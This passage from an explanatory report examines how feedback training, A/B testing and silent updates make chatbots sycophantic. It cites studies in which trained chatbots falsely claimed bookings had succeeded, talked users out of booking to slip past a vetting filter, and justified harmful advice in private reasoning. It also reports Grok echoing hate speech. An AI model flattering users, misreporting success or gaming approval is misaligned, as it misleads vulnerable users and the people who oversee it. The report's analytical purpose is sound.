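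Attempts to prevent the damage had mixed results. The researchers first added ordinary safety data to the training. Even when safety data made up three-quarters of the total, harmful behaviour fell only slightly. The model's scores on safety benchmarks improved, however, so a developer relying on them would have concluded that the fix had worked.

In a further experiment, GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and vetoed harmful ones before training. This often helped. In the booking setting, it stopped the false claims of success, but the chatbot being trained learned instead to talk users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. In the therapy and political settings, the vetoes removed many of the worst conversations, but the chatbot could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that got through.

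Public tests for sycophancy and toxicity often did not detect the change. When 2% of users were vulnerable, they showed no difference from the original model. The model's written reasoning was also of limited help. When the researchers had it think in a private scratchpad before replying, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

This is evidence that targeted harm can arise from ordinary feedback training, but it doesn't show how often that happens. Commercial chatbots are also rewarded for accuracy and safety, and real users are less predictable than a language model simulating them. Williams and colleagues argue that their findings depend only on a small group of real users rewarding bad answers. That assumption is modest, but it is harder to know whether the group would be consistent enough for training to detect it among hundreds of millions of other people's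 ratings.

### Sources of agreement besides thumbs

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested the premise that people generally reward flattery, which should make any system trained on their choices sycophantic, and found it too simple. Their work comes from Meta, which has a commercial interest in the answer, but their method improves on simply counting agreement because it separates cases in which the user deserved agreement from those in which the user needed correcting.

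In three public datasets where people chose between replies, the preferred reply was graded more agreeable than its rival more often than it was graded less agreeable. The gap between the two shares was 10.6 percentage points in an Anthropic dataset of crowdworkers' choices, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on competing models, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which draws on annotators in five countries. Ties were the most common result in all three datasets, and the preference for agreement was often strongest when the user was right.

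The Chatbot Arena result is less reassuring for consumer chatbots. People there judge answers to their own questions, so their choices most resemble those a company collects from its own users. When they made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, their preference for the more agreeable reply rose to 23.4 points. In Community Alignment, that preference was slightly negative, at −2.3. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the two settings put people in different roles. The researchers graded the data with an automated judge that matched human labels about 92% of the time, and they did not train a model on any of it.

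Training can also enlarge a small bias, even one that doesn't come from users. Some developers replace human raters with a language model that scores replies against a written rubric. In a second experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write rubrics for 20 admirable-sounding values. Its rubric for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers trained a small Llama model on each rubric and compared it with one trained on the opposite rubric. The gap in unwarranted agreement grew from 0.34 percentage points after 10 training steps to 2.95 points after 1,000.

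Compared with a neutral judge, the rubrics raised unwarranted agreement by only about two points, from 37.9% to 39.9%. The researchers had picked values that were likely to raise it. When values were chosen at random, some raised agreement and others lowered it.

Training for a friendlier tone had a larger effect. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) instructed GPT-4o to rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations in a warmer tone without changing the facts. They then trained five models, including the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten replies. They used no ratings or preference data.

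The warm models made more mistakes than the original models on questions with checkable answers. Their error rate was higher by 7.4 percentage points on average, and by 8.6 points on medical questions. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, well above this average. The gap grew to 11 points when users stated a false belief and to 11.9 points when they expressed sadness. Retraining on the same conversations in a cold, direct style did not consistently raise the error rate, which suggests that the warmth caused the increase, not retraining itself.

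The warm models did about as well as the originals on broad knowledge and mathematics, apart from the smallest model on one test, and they refused harmful requests at similar rates. A similar update could therefore pass capability tests and launch-blocking tests for malicious use and still make a model worse at correcting a sad user who is wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues caution that commercial developers use more elaborate training, and that messages combining emotion with a factual question may be rare. OpenAI wrote in its first post on the rollback that the April update adjusted the model's default personality to make it feel more intuitive and effective. Those adjustments may have added to the sycophancy even without the signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, though nobody outside the company can check.

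Sycophancy can also increase after training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the user's message. Unwarranted agreement rose in every model, by 7 percentage points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference. When a long conversation separated the profile from the message, the profile's added effect shrank to between 1.8 and 3.9 points.

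The profiles and messages were synthetic, so these figures do not estimate how often real users get such replies. But they support OpenAI's observation that memory can make sycophancy worse, so developers have a reason to test models with access to user profiles.

The same experiment suggests that a popular chatbot doesn't have to be sycophantic. With no profile, the 14 models agreed inappropriately in 0.18% to 47.88% of cases on the same messages. Their developers have not disclosed enough about training to show how much of that range comes from the use of feedback.

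### The case for using feedback

When OpenAI admitted its mistake, it still defended the thumbs signal, writing that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. This is reasonable, because the user often knows things that no annotator can, such as whether the code ran or whether the reply answered the question they meant to ask. In Meta's experiment, Love and helpfulness generally went together, and people also gave hearts to factual answers they thought were correct. OpenAI's help page *What to expect when models change* still describes feedback as playing an important role in model updates.

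But this defence supports using feedback to find faults more than using it as a training target. A developer can read conversations that users disliked, work out what went wrong and fix it with a different training signal. That uses the information in a thumbs-down without teaching the model to seek approval. Someone still has to judge whether the response was at fault, because users also vote down correct refusals and unwelcome facts.

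As a solution, OpenAI promised on 29 April 2025 to change what its feedback measures and "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, explain why this is difficult. A user may not regret following a chatbot's advice until weeks later, after many other conversations and events, so the developer can't easily tell which reply to penalise. Approval arrives within seconds and is linked to a particular message, so training tends to optimise for approval. Han and colleagues ran into a version of this problem and warned that very long-term signals such as retention can be much harder to predict from replies.

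Retention would also be a poor substitute for welfare. A person may return every day because a chatbot is useful or because they have come to depend on it, and both count as success by this measure. Anderson and colleagues instead propose asking people about outcomes such as regret and progress towards their goals, and offering an optional mode that developers train and evaluate for well-being. Their position paper argues for such a mode but does not test one.

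Another option is to let users choose the tone. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and older models* points to new controls for warmth and enthusiasm. These let people who dislike flattery avoid a default shaped by other users' clicks, but they may not protect those who turn the warmth up. Ibrahim and colleagues found that instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, could also reduce accuracy, though less consistently. When users stated false beliefs, accuracy fell by up to 12 percentage points in one model and 14 in another. OpenAI's controls may work differently, so the company would need to test accuracy at each setting, including with users who are upset and mistaken.

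## What A/B tests measure and what they miss

A developer may train candidate models on users' reactions, then collect more reactions in an A/B test to choose which candidate to release. A model that has learned to please users will probably do well in a test of how pleased they are, so the test adds a real check only if it also measures something else.

### How an A/B test decides a launch

The simplest A/B test randomly splits users into two groups, called arms. One arm keeps the current model and the other gets the new one. With enough people, the arms will be nearly alike in age, habits, mood and anything else that might matter, including things nobody has measured. If their behavior then differs by more than chance would explain, the new model is the cause. Comparing this month with last month would not support that conclusion, because holidays, exams and news also change how people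 use a chatbot.

Before the test begins, the developer should choose a primary metric that the candidate is supposed to improve, such as the share of users who return the next day. It should also choose guardrail metrics that must not get worse, such as crashes and slow pages for a website. The test runs for a fixed period, usually short compared with the months that people will spend using the product. The candidate passes if the primary metric improves by more than chance would explain and no guardrail metric clearly worsens.

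Under this rule, a candidate passes when a guardrail metric shows no clear change, whether because the candidate is harmless or because the test was too small or too short to reveal the harm.

OpenAI did not set out such a rule in its account of the April 2025 update, or say which user reactions counted most, whether a bad result on any measure could stop a launch, or how long the test ran. It admitted that its A/B tests "didn't have the right signals" to show sycophancy in enough detail. A thumbs-down is the closest to a guardrail metric among the reactions OpenAI measured, but users who enjoy a compliment have little reason to click it.

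### Return rates at ChatGPT

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI began tracking how many people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month in early 2023, when it hired an audience measurement firm that it later bought. Nick Turley told them that this was controversial at the time. His colleagues were used to judging their work by whether a demonstration impressed people, and some asked why it mattered whether anyone used the product. By April 2025, daily and weekly return rates counted in favour of HH, the update that OpenAI later withdrew. Later that year, the company set a target for growth in daily users.

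OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong defended the measure, saying a user's return "shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". The company describes its aim as "healthy engagement".

The defence has some merit. People can switch to a rival chatbot in seconds, and those who keep getting broken code or useless answers presumably will. Returning also takes more effort than clicking thumbs up or thumbs down, so it may be better evidence of whether the answer helped. Someone who keeps returning to ChatGPT to draft emails probably finds it useful.

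But the return rate also rises when users become dependent, and it doesn't distinguish them from satisfied users. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told the reporters that training chatbots to keep people coming back presented risks, and that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". OpenAI had encountered the problem in 2020 through Replika, a companion app built on its technology. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal tendencies.

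Daily return also counts each user at most once a day, whether they ask one question or talk to the chatbot for six hours, so it can't show that a regular user's habit has become much more intense. Measuring time spent would reveal this, but a developer that treated more time as success would mistake the increase for an improvement.

When a company releases the chatbot version with the highest return rate, it selects for whatever brings people back, including flattery, even if it doesn't use return rates in training.

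### Answers people like and shouldn't trust

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether people like answers that mislead them. They first measured how often 11 models affirm what a user has done or plans to do. The models, listed in an earlier preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), were GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 1.5 Flash and seven open-weight models. The GPT-4o version dates from November 2024, so these results do not depend on the April 2025 update.

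The researchers used three sets of messages:

- **Requests for advice (3,027).** Human advisers endorsed the user's action in 39% of cases. The models' rate was 48% higher on average.
- **Reddit posts about personal disputes (2,000).** The community had judged every poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.
- **Statements about harmful or dishonest actions (6,560).** The models endorsed 47% of them.

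The paper's headline result is that the models affirmed users 49% more often than humans did. This appears to be a gap in percentage points rather than a ratio, because it is close to the average of the three results and the human rate for the Reddit posts is zero by design.

The rates for the advice requests and harmful statements also leave out replies that took no explicit side. For the typical model, that left 885 of the 3,027 advice requests and 1,432 of the 6,560 statements. For the Reddit posts, Cheng and colleagues instructed the models to output only a verdict, which chatbots don't normally do. They report in the preprint that other ways of counting gave the same pattern, but these figures don't measure the share of all ChatGPT replies that are sycophantic.

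The three experiments with people, which had 2,405 participants in all, are more relevant to A/B testing. In two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, participants spent eight rounds discussing a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o. The table gives the estimated effect of a sycophantic reply, compared with a critical one, in points on a seven-point scale.

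| Experiment | Participants | Belief that one was right | Willingness to make amends | Rated quality of reply | Likelihood of returning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying the tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
| Imagined dispute, varying the stated author | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

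A typical A/B test would capture something like the last two columns, where sycophancy looks like an improvement, but not the effects on judgment. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the dispute, and 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a sycophantic one.

People trusted a reply less when they were told it came from an AI rather than a human, but it shifted their judgment just as much. A warmer or cooler tone made no difference to their judgment either. Many described the sycophantic replies as objective or fair, so asking users in a survey whether a chatbot had been honest with them would not have exposed the problem.

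These results call for caution, partly because the "likelihood of returning" is what people predicted after a single session, and nobody checked whether they did return. The comparison was also with a model that disapproved. In the live chats, Cheng and colleagues had instructed it to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", which most people would dislike. They also had no verdict on who was at fault in those conflicts, so some participants may have been right to feel more justified.

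Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) used a fairer comparison in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They gave 500 people short conversations with three unlabelled versions of the same model, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and asked which they would most want to keep talking to. The sycophantic version received 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who picked it were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. A company that recorded only which version won would miss this difference.

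### Small groups and heavy users

Even a good measure of harm can mislead a developer who looks only at its average. Researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had evidence of this before the April 2025 update. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) combined a survey of ChatGPT users, an automated analysis of conversations and a month-long randomized trial.

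The survey drew 4,076 responses in November 2024, 1,743 from particularly heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode and the rest from a random selection of voice users. The two groups gave broadly similar answers on average, and only a minority in each considered ChatGPT a friend. But the team found differences among users when it ran automated classifiers on the conversations of about 6,000 heavy users to detect emotional cues such as affection, pet names or requests for support. Most people showed most of these cues rarely or never, while the top tenth showed them regularly, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. Phang and colleagues warned that effects on such a group "may not be noticeable when averaging or sampling across the whole platform".

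The trial tested the effects of changing the chatbot itself. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) give the full results in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations, for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. Of 2,539 recruits, 981 finished.

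The version people were randomly assigned affected how long they talked. The text group averaged 4.35 minutes a day, the neutral voice group 5.56 and the engaging voice group 6.16. After adjusting for time spent, the researchers found that both voice groups were slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than the text group. People assigned personal conversations were slightly lonelier but less dependent than those assigned open-ended ones. Although assignment was random, the adjustment weakens these comparisons because the version people received changed how long they used it, so groups matched on time may differ in other ways.

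In the study's best-known finding, people who spent more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier and more dependent on it, and they socialised less. This is a correlation, because the researchers did not assign anyone to heavy use. People who socialised less at the start also tended to use the chatbot more. The link remained after the researchers controlled for starting levels, but something like a breakup during the month could have caused both the loneliness and the long conversations. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Participants as a whole became slightly less lonely and socialised less, but Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season might explain those changes.

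So the trial doesn't show that making a chatbot more engaging harms people. The engaging voice increased use, and its users did no worse on average than the text group. But the engaging voice was also the most common version among the heaviest tenth of users, at least when combined with open-ended conversation. With about 109 people in each of its nine conditions, the trial could not have detected a serious harm that affects one person in a thousand.

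### The arithmetic of a rare harm

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives a sense of how rare such harms might be. According to Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis*, the company estimated that about 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of a psychotic or manic emergency. With 800 million weekly users, 0.07% would be 560,000 people.

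The estimate counts signs in people's messages, which are not diagnoses, and it does not show that ChatGPT caused them, since people with psychosis use chatbots too. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that OpenAI called its numbers rough. The company gave figures of about 0.15% each for signs of suicidal thinking and of emotional dependence, but the categories overlap, so their percentages can't be added together. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the analysis came after the release of GPT-5, so the rate under GPT-4o may have been different. Mental health professionals told them that OpenAI may be understating the risk, because 5% to 15% of people may be prone to delusional thinking. That range doesn't conflict with OpenAI's estimate, because many more people are prone to delusions than show signs of them in a given week.

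Even a rough figure is enough to show the statistical problem. Imagine an A/B test with 100,000 users in each arm. The new version raises daily return from 50% to 51%, and it also raises the number of people showing signs of psychosis or mania by 30%, from 70 to 91. To judge whether a difference could be due to chance, analysts divide it by its standard error, which is roughly how much such a difference would vary if they repeated the test many times:

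z = (p₂ − p₁) / √(2p(1 − p)/n)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates in the two arms, p is their average and n is the number of users in each arm. By convention, a difference is statistically significant if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which would happen in 5% of tests if the versions were the same.

| Outcome | Old version | New version | Extra people | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returned the next day | 50,000 | 51,000 | 1,000 | 4.5 |
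| Showed signs of psychosis or mania | 70 | 91 | 21 | 1.7 |

The gain in return rate is very unlikely to be due to chance. The 30% increase in harm is not statistically significant, so a developer following the usual rule would record no change and launch. Across 800 million weekly users, that increase would mean 168,000 more people showing these signs each week.

If the new version really raised the rate from 0.07% to 0.091%, a test of this size would reach the 1.96 threshold only about 38% of the time, so missing it was the more likely outcome. A developer concerned only with increases could lower the threshold to 1.645, which the example's result barely exceeds, but the chance of detecting the harm would still be only about one in two.

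A larger test would solve this part of the problem. Detecting the increase 80% of the time takes about 290,000 users in each arm, and the two arms together would be less than 0.1% of 800 million users. Detecting the one-point rise in daily return takes only about 39,000 users in each arm. A company that sizes its tests to measure return will tend to make them too small to measure harm, even though it has enough users to measure both.

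The harm is even harder to see in averages. If the 21 extra people each rated their well-being at 1 instead of 5, the average for the whole arm would fall by less than 0.001, which no one would notice on a chart.

### Harms that appear after the test

An A/B test measures only what happens before it ends. Most experiments on sycophancy are limited in the same way because they last a single session. Ibrahim and colleagues ran a longer one with 1,364 people in the United States. Some had no assigned chatbot, and the others discussed personal problems with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o in 12 conversations over three weeks.

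From session to session, the sycophantic version looked like the better product. Compared with the neutral group, its users found conversations more helpful and felt better afterward, and their sense of being understood grew faster. They also became nearly as likely to want to take personal problems to the chatbot as to friends and family.

But they reported being less satisfied with their real-life social interactions, averaging 5.51 on a seven-point scale against 5.70 in the neutral group. They spent just as much time with other people. The researchers suggest that the chatbot made people feel almost as understood as their friends and family did, so those relationships felt less satisfying by comparison. If so, a company could not see the effect in its usage data, because the change was in how people felt about time they spent away from the chatbot.

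The difference is small, and the evidence for it is only moderately strong. Ibrahim and colleagues planned to measure social satisfaction but classed it as exploratory, and three of their four main outcomes showed no significant effect: feeling understood by other people, intellectual humility, and rating oneself above others. They also chose topics in which the user was considering something unwise, so the chatbot had more chances to agree harmfully than it would with most users. It is unknown whether the effect would grow, level off or fade after three weeks.

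Ibrahim and colleagues also found no sign that the experiment's effects on their main outcomes were concentrated among people with weak social ties or high trust in AI, which suggests that harm isn't always confined to a vulnerable few. A developer may therefore need to look for slight harm spread across millions of people as well as severe harm in a tiny group. Studying only heavy users would miss the slight, widespread harm.

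### Harms nobody records

A developer can't use a harm as a guardrail metric unless it records that harm. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in spring 2025 OpenAI's investigations team was searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. Nobody could have compared the two arms of the April A/B test on those signs without first building a way to count them, however large or long the test was. OpenAI has since begun searching for discussions of suicide and self-harm.

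Some harms don't show up in the conversation. A chatbot may encourage someone to quit a job or cut off a sibling, and the consequences come later, outside the chat. If a user stops logging in because they are in hospital, the usage data looks the same as if they had lost interest.

A/B tests may even count other harms as successes. *Characterizing the spiral*, a review of how chatbots may contribute to delusions, cites work on chat logs by Moore and colleagues, who found that conversations tended to continue and users became more engaged when chatbots endorsed users' delusions or ascribed grand significance to them. This is a correlation, and people with strong delusions may simply write more and draw more agreement from the chatbot. But an A/B test that rewarded longer conversations would still count these conversations as successes.

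### Better test designs

The most direct improvement is to measure the model's behaviour as well as the user's reaction. Flattery is far more common than psychosis, so a test can detect a change in it with a much smaller sample. If the share of sycophantic replies rose from 10% to 15% (invented figures), graders would need only about 700 replies from each arm, each from a different user, to detect the increase 80% of the time. OpenAI did something similar in its early A/B tests of GPT-5, comparing how often sycophantic replies occurred in real traffic. With a similar count for HH, the staff who were worried about its tone would have had a number to weigh against the return rate.

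A developer should still count signs of harm in users, because replies that graders consider harmless may affect some people badly. Detection errors are a serious problem for these counts. Suppose the detector in the earlier example catches every real case but also wrongly flags one healthy user in a thousand. Each arm gains about 100 false cases, and the comparison becomes 170 against 191. The difference is still 21 people, but z falls from 1.7 to 1.1. For a harm this rare, clinicians may need to review the cases that even a very accurate detector flags.

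The launch rule could also require evidence that the new version does not raise harm too much, rather than block it only when harm has clearly risen. The developer would set the largest increase it could accept and launch only if the data ruled out a larger one. In the example, the 95% confidence interval runs from a small decrease to an increase of about two-thirds, so the new version would fail. A version that did not increase harm would need about 250,000 users in each arm to have an 80% chance of ruling out a 30% increase. The rule would delay some good updates, but it would remove the incentive to run a small test.

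Heavy users need a separate analysis. Suppose that 1,000 people in each arm were already heavy users, that they account for half of the 70 cases under the old version, and that the new version harms only them. Their cases rise from 35 to 56. The increase is still 21 people, but z is now about 2.25, because the analysis no longer includes random variation among everyone else. The developer must identify these users from their behaviour before the test. If it uses their behaviour during the test, and the new version turns some people into heavy users, the heavy users in the two arms will be different kinds of people.

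To detect slower harms, the developer can keep a holdout, a small random group that stays on the old version for months after everyone else has moved. Holdouts are particularly useful for products that change often. Suppose ten updates in a row each raise a harm by 5%. With 100,000 users per arm, no single update is likely to produce a detectable change, since the expected z is about 0.3. Together, the updates raise the harm by 63%, and a comparison with the holdout gives a z of about 3.2. The comparison would not show which update was responsible, and people in the holdout would miss improvements, including safety fixes. The developer would have to end the holdout if the old version turned out to be the more dangerous one.

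Surveys can measure outcomes that don't appear in usage data. With only about 390 people per arm, a survey would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one Ibrahim and colleagues found on social satisfaction. A company could therefore ask a random sample from each arm about their relationships, their decisions and whether they regret following the chatbot's advice. The sample should include people who have quit the product, though they are the least likely to answer.

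All of this makes the test look more like psychological research, which raises the question of consent. Phang and colleagues argued that ChatGPT users should know about and opt in to any experiment on their emotional well-being, and they recruited paid volunteers for their own trial. Volunteers differ from ordinary users, so a company that tested only volunteers might miss the people most at risk. But an ordinary A/B test of a chatbot's personality may already affect users' well-being, whether or not anyone measures the effect. Counting harms doesn't create that risk, and it gives the developer a reason to stop the test early.

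## Changes to system prompts, versions and defaults

Developers can A/B test only the changes they know they are making. In 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok and Anthropic's chatbot Claude both went wrong after staff changed the instructions or software around the model, sometimes without realising what the change would do.

### Changes that need no new training

A developer can change a chatbot in less visible ways than retraining the model, editing its prompt or switching the default. Examples in *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) include storing the weights less precisely to save money, altering safety filters or search tools, and running a model differently in a chatbot app than in the API.

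In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) that GPT-5.6 Luna would become the default model for free users. The change may well have helped them. In OpenAI's internal test on financial, medical and legal questions, answers with at least one factual error were about 62% less common with Luna than with the older GPT-5.5 Instant.

The table gives an example of each route and the checks that the company described.

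| What changed | Example | Checks described |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, under the same name | GPT-4o, April 2025 | Offline evaluations, staff testing, safety evaluations, A/B test |
| System prompt | Grok on X, May 2025 | Code review, which someone got around |
| Code that supplies instructions | Grok on X, July 2025 | None mentioned in reports of xAI's statement |
| Serving software and hardware | Claude, August 2025 | Benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics, staff spot checks, release to a small group first |
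| Default model | ChatGPT's free tier, August 2026 | Internal test of factual errors; system card |

These are single cases, so they don't show what each company always does. But a prompt change might get less scrutiny than new weights because it looks like a text edit and because companies choose it partly for speed, as OpenAI did when it patched GPT-4o's prompt before the April 2025 rollback.

### Grok in May and July 2025

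xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, runs Grok as a private chatbot and as an account that replies to public posts on the social network X. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the X account's prompt to make it give a specific response on a political topic. Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, including one about a baseball player's statistics, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). The outlet reported that this went on for a few hours.

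In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI called the change unauthorized and admitted that someone had bypassed its code review for prompts. It did not name the person or say when it had reversed the change. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, add checks to stop employees from changing prompts without review, and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

By xAI's own account, someone skipped a review. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* describes a similar failure in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources and xAI also blamed an unauthorized change. Willison (2025), in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, quotes a since-deleted post in which Igor Babuschkin of xAI said an employee had changed the prompt without asking anyone for confirmation. Neither case has any evident connection with engagement,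 but both show that one employee could change what Grok told the public.

The July episode did involve engagement. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated code that fed into Grok's X account, and the update unexpectedly brought back retired instructions. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the account, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. During that time, Grok posted antisemitic tropes and white nationalist talking points, KEYT reported. xAI noticed the problem on the morning of 8 July. If that was morning in Pacific time, the account stayed up for at least three more hours, despite the monitoring promised in May.

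xAI ran ablations, removing parts of Grok's instructions to see what difference each made, and blamed three lines (result reproduced in Willison, 2025). One told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and "keep it engaging". According to xAI, these lines led Grok to ignore its core values in some cases to make a reply engaging, and to reinforce whatever leanings users had already expressed, including hate speech.

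This resembles sycophancy, and the line about tone is close to the "match the user's vibe" instruction that OpenAI removed from GPT-4o's prompt. But an instruction to be engaging is different from an engagement metric, and nothing in xAI's explanation suggests that the company chose the lines because they brought people back. It also gave no measurements separating the effect of "keep it engaging" from that of the other two lines. Whatever xAI's reasons for writing the instructions, it had already retired them, and they returned because it controlled its code poorly.

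xAI said it removed the old code, rebuilt the system to prevent further abuse and would publish the new prompt. It had made much the same promise about publication in May. Yet when Willison searched the history of xAI's published prompts, the line about political correctness was not there. He criticised the company for updating the public collection by hand and recommended publishing each prompt automatically when it goes live.

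A few days later, xAI fixed two more faults in a newer model, Grok 4. When users asked for its surname, Grok searched the web and found a viral meme about the time it called itself "MechaHitler". When they asked for its opinion, it sometimes searched for what Musk or xAI had said, to align itself with the company. Willison (2025) reported that xAI changed the prompts and shared the details on GitHub. The surname fault shows that a chatbot with web search can behave differently because the web has changed, even if its developer has altered nothing.

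### Anthropic's infrastructure faults

Claude's answers got worse in August and early September 2025 because of three overlapping faults in the software that runs the model, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). The faults were unrelated to engagement or the wording of a prompt.

The first began on 5 August, when the company's systems started sending some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer conversations. This affected about 0.8% of requests until 29 August, when a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic among servers made it far more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. If a user's request went to the wrong server, their follow-up questions were likely to go there too. Among people who used the coding tool Claude Code during the period, about 30% had at least one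 message misrouted.

On 25 August, a faulty setting on some servers caused a second problem, in which the model occasionally produced text that made no sense in context, such as Thai or Chinese characters in an English answer. The third fault came from an attempted repair, when engineers rewrote the code that picks each next word and removed a workaround they thought they no longer needed. The workaround had been hiding a deeper bug that could discard the most probable word. Anthropic confirmed this fault in Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in other models.

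Anthropic's checks for such changes included safety evaluations and release to a small group first, but its tests did not capture the decline, partly because Claude often reaches a good answer despite an isolated mistake. The symptoms also differed between platforms, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Complaints began in early August, but the company could not at first distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation late in the month and deployed the routing fix on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began.

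The review was incomplete because the checks took place but missed the problem. In response, Anthropic built more sensitive tests and promised to run them continuously on the live service. It also said users' reports had helped isolate the faults and asked people to keep reporting problems with the thumbs-down button.

The postmortem describes poor answers rather than dangerous ones, but it is relevant to safety. An engineer who changes how traffic moves between servers has little reason to think of the change as an update to the chatbot, and a rule that requires review only for announced new versions would not cover it.

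### Dated versions and moving defaults

Programmers usually reach a model through an API, which lets their software send it requests. They can often ask for a dated version, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, which is supposed to stay the same. They can also use an alias, a general name such as gpt-5 that the developer can point to a newer version at any time. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, kept the alias deepseek-chat through ten documented releases in nineteen months, according to Abraham and Bucknall.

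Users of a chatbot app, like programmers who call a model by an alias, get whichever version the developer currently serves. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine developers that sell API access. All nine offered dated or otherwise versioned names, but only two published a central list showing which version each alias currently referred to. None of the seven that also ran a chatbot disclosed the exact version behind it. Of these seven, only Mistral recorded updates to its chatbot in its notes for programmers.

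Businesses can partly protect themselves. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes that they treat a new model version like any other software they depend on, test it on their own tasks and refuse to adopt it if it fails. This requires a version that stays fixed while they test. Someone using a chatbot app cannot refuse a new version in this way and may not know that the model has changed.

A fixed version name doesn't fully guarantee the same behavior either, because the filters and other software around the model can differ. Microsoft's Azure service, for example, switches on content filtering by default for OpenAI's models, while OpenAI's own API does not apply the same filter. A researcher who tests one service can't assume the result holds for the other, let alone for ChatGPT.

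### Repeating the same prompts

Outsiders can look for silent updates by sending the same prompts at different times and comparing the answers. *RADE* (2026) proposes a simple measure of how much changed between one version, *t*, and the next:

D = Pr[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)]

Here g(x) is the type of outcome for a prompt *x*, such as answering, refusing or passing the user to a person. If 30 of 1,000 prompts lead to a different type of outcome, D is 3%. The comparison identifies prompts that someone should inspect, but not whether the changes were good or bad. It also misses changes within a type. If the old version criticised a bad business plan and the new one praises it, both have answered, so the change does not add to D. Testing for sycophancy therefore requires grading the content of the answers.

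The best-known early study of this kind, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then the models behind ChatGPT. In the first reported results, GPT-4's accuracy at saying whether a number was prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, according to VentureBeat.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor found that all 500 numbers in the test were prime, a flaw that made a change in the model's habitual guess look like a loss of mathematical ability. TechTalks' *The truth about ChatGPT's degrading capabilities* (2023) explains that they found the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". When they tried 500 composite numbers, the decline disappeared. In a later summary, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) concluded that there was no evidence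 of lost capability, though behaviour had changed for certain prompts and users needed slightly different ones to get the same performance.

Chen and colleagues later reported results for both prime and composite numbers, and accuracy still fell, from 84% for the March version to 51% for the June version. If the set was evenly balanced, a model that always answered "prime" would score 50%, so the March version was apparently doing more than guessing. *Analyzing ChatGPT's Behavior Shifts Over Time* partly attributes the decline to the June version being less likely to follow an instruction to work step by step. That supports the critics' distinction between losing an ability and using it less often.

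A change in a chatbot's behaviour can matter as much for safety as a loss of ability. If a chatbot stops correcting deluded users, it is more dangerous than before, even if a different prompt would make it correct them again.

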